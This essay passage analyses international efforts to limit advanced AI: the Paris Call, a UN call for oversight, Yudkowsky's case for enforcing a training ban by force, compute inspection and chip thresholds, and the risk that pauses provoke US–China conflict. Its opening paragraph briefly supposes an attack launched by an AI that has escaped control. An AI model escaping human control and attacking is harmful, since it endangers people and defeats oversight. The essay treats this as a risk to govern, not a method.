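On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts might help a smaller country recognise that an attack came from an escaped AI. But the declaration can do little about a shift in power between the United States and China, since neither signed it.

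Two weeks later, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His call is not binding, but such a framework could give a say to the nuclear powers that Plan A largely leaves out. The United Nations would find it hard to enforce the framework against the countries that matter most, because the United States, China and Russia can each veto Security Council decisions to authorise sanctions or force.

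### Enforcing a ban by force

Eliezer Yudkowsky was blunter about enforcement than any of these governments. In a March 2023 *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He argued that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wrote that they should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the ban, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

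Many readers took this as a call for violence. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen objected that people were using a catastrophe they could not rule out to justify physical violence and death on a large scale. Others worried that the article would encourage people to attack AI companies.

Yudkowsky replied that he wanted states to enforce a treaty and did not want individuals to attack anyone. He argued that all law rests on force, because someone who breaks it goes to jail, and the police may shoot a prisoner who tries to escape. He thought it more honest to admit this than to propose a treaty and hide that enforcing it may require force.

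This is a good answer to the charge that he was encouraging terrorism, and it applies to any ban meant to be effective, including one that Sanders might negotiate. But the comparison with policing does not hold between great powers. Police can arrest a suspect because they are much stronger, and the suspect usually lives under a legislature with a recognised right to make the law. Nobody has such power over China or the United States, and a country outside a treaty has not agreed to obey it. An air strike on either would be an act of war against a nuclear power. Yudkowsky accepts that risk because he is nearly certain that superintelligence would otherwise kill everyone. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 2 per cent could support the same treaty and still refuse to enforce it with air strikes.

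Later drafts set out more steps before the use of force. A draft treaty that accompanied Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book lets states take "protective actions" against any country, signatory or not, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, states would first try measures such as trade restrictions or an appeal to the Security Council. They could then sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy its equipment by military action. The draft justifies this as self-defence under the UN Charter. Many lawyers would dispute that, since the Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack.

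The invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows that enforcement can itself cause large-scale violence. The United States and Britain justified it largely by claiming that Iraq was hiding banned weapons from inspectors. Iraq no longer had such stockpiles, and the war and the fighting that followed killed well over 100,000 people. Evidence of a secret AI project might be even harder to judge, because a data centre used to train a forbidden model can look the same from outside as one used to answer customers' questions.

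Better inspection reduces the need for harsh penalties. Suppose a state would gain 100 by cheating without being caught, and would gain nothing and suffer a penalty if inspectors caught it. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to be greater than 100 to deter the state. If they catch nine in ten, a penalty of just over 11 is enough, and if they catch only one in five, it has to be more than 400. Cutting off a country's supply of new chips might be enough when inspectors catch nine in ten, but governments might start to consider bombing when inspectors catch only one in five.

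### What inspectors could check

Arms control became easier when the superpowers could see each other's weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile launchers, which satellites could count, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Inspectors watched the destruction and monitored the gates of a missile factory in each country for 13 years.

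The ban on biological weapons, also signed in 1972, had no system of inspection. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. AI resembles biology in this respect, but it currently depends on a very large number of advanced chips, which are easier to find.

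Only a few companies can make these chips, so inspectors could start by counting them at the factories, as they once counted missiles. Satellite images can show large data centres and their cooling equipment, and grid records show how much power they use. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading chip from 2022, needs roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as a small city, but a group of 16 needs only about 20 kilowatts and would fit in an ordinary building.

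The draft treaty uses this difference. It would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored site, and it would forbid training that took more than 10²⁴ calculations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at best, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach the limit, so small hidden groups of chips would pose little danger at first. But 100,000 of them would reach it in about seven hours, so inspectors would have to know what the large sites were running as well as how many chips they held.

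Verifying what a data centre computes is much harder. Its owner could keep tamper-proof records of the work, and inspectors could rerun random samples to check them. But governments have never tested such a system against a determined rival. Inspectors might also learn commercial and military secrets, or the best places to bomb. Rendall and colleagues leave open whether states would accept the necessary monitoring, even if it worked.

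Existing chips are another problem. The AI Futures Project estimates that two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of them. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, they would still miss the equivalent of 300,000. A single site holding that many would be easy to notice, but a government could spread the chips over many smaller sites.

Limits on computing would also weaken with time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a project that needed 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 in five years. Governments would then have to lower the limit repeatedly and watch far more people, or stop researchers from looking for better algorithms. Compliance with a ban on research would be even harder to check, because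 an important idea can fit on a page.

Computing limits are probably most useful for gaining a few years. The chips are still scarce, and the leading projects still need enormous sites. The longer governments wait to start counting chips, the more they will have to find.

### The danger of being overtaken

Opponents of a pause argue that it could cause the conflict it is meant to prevent. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, though he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. If China pulled ahead while American companies waited, it might use its advantage to seize Taiwan or make demands that the United States would fight to resist.

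If China is six months behind the United States and keeps working, a 90-day pause in all American progress would halve the lead, and a second would eliminate it. One such pause would therefore leave the United States ahead, but a rule that required one before each new generation of AI could not last long unless China followed it too.

If the American lead shrank, China would have less reason to launch a preventive attack, because it would no longer expect to fall hopelessly behind. But the United States might have more reason to attack, because it would be about to lose its advantage. The RAND researchers thought a country was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, so this objection deserves more attention than supporters of a pause usually give it.

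The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without agreeing on inspections. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began again, and in about two months it carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. It had clearly prepared during the pause. The United States resumed testing within weeks, and neither side attacked the other. The episode supports the fear that a rival will use an unverified pause to get ahead, but it doesn't show that discovering this leads to war. The comparison is limited, because superintelligence might give a country a decisive strategic advantage, which no series of nuclear tests could have done.

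Leopold Aschenbrenner drew the opposite lesson from the danger of losing control. As Rendall and colleagues recount, he wanted the United States to race ahead and then "cash in" part of its lead to make AI safe, while negotiating with China from a position of strength. They object that this assumes China would not launch a preventive war first, and that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home.

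An agreed pause with inspections avoids much of this, because neither country expects the other to pull ahead while it lasts. But China would be agreeing to stay behind, and would probably want something in return, such as access to chips or a share of the profits from American AI. The United States would have to give up hope of a larger lead. Both would also have to plan for the end of the pause. If each had spent the pause developing better algorithms and stockpiling chips, the first to resume could advance suddenly, and the other would have to decide within weeks whether to try to catch up or attack.
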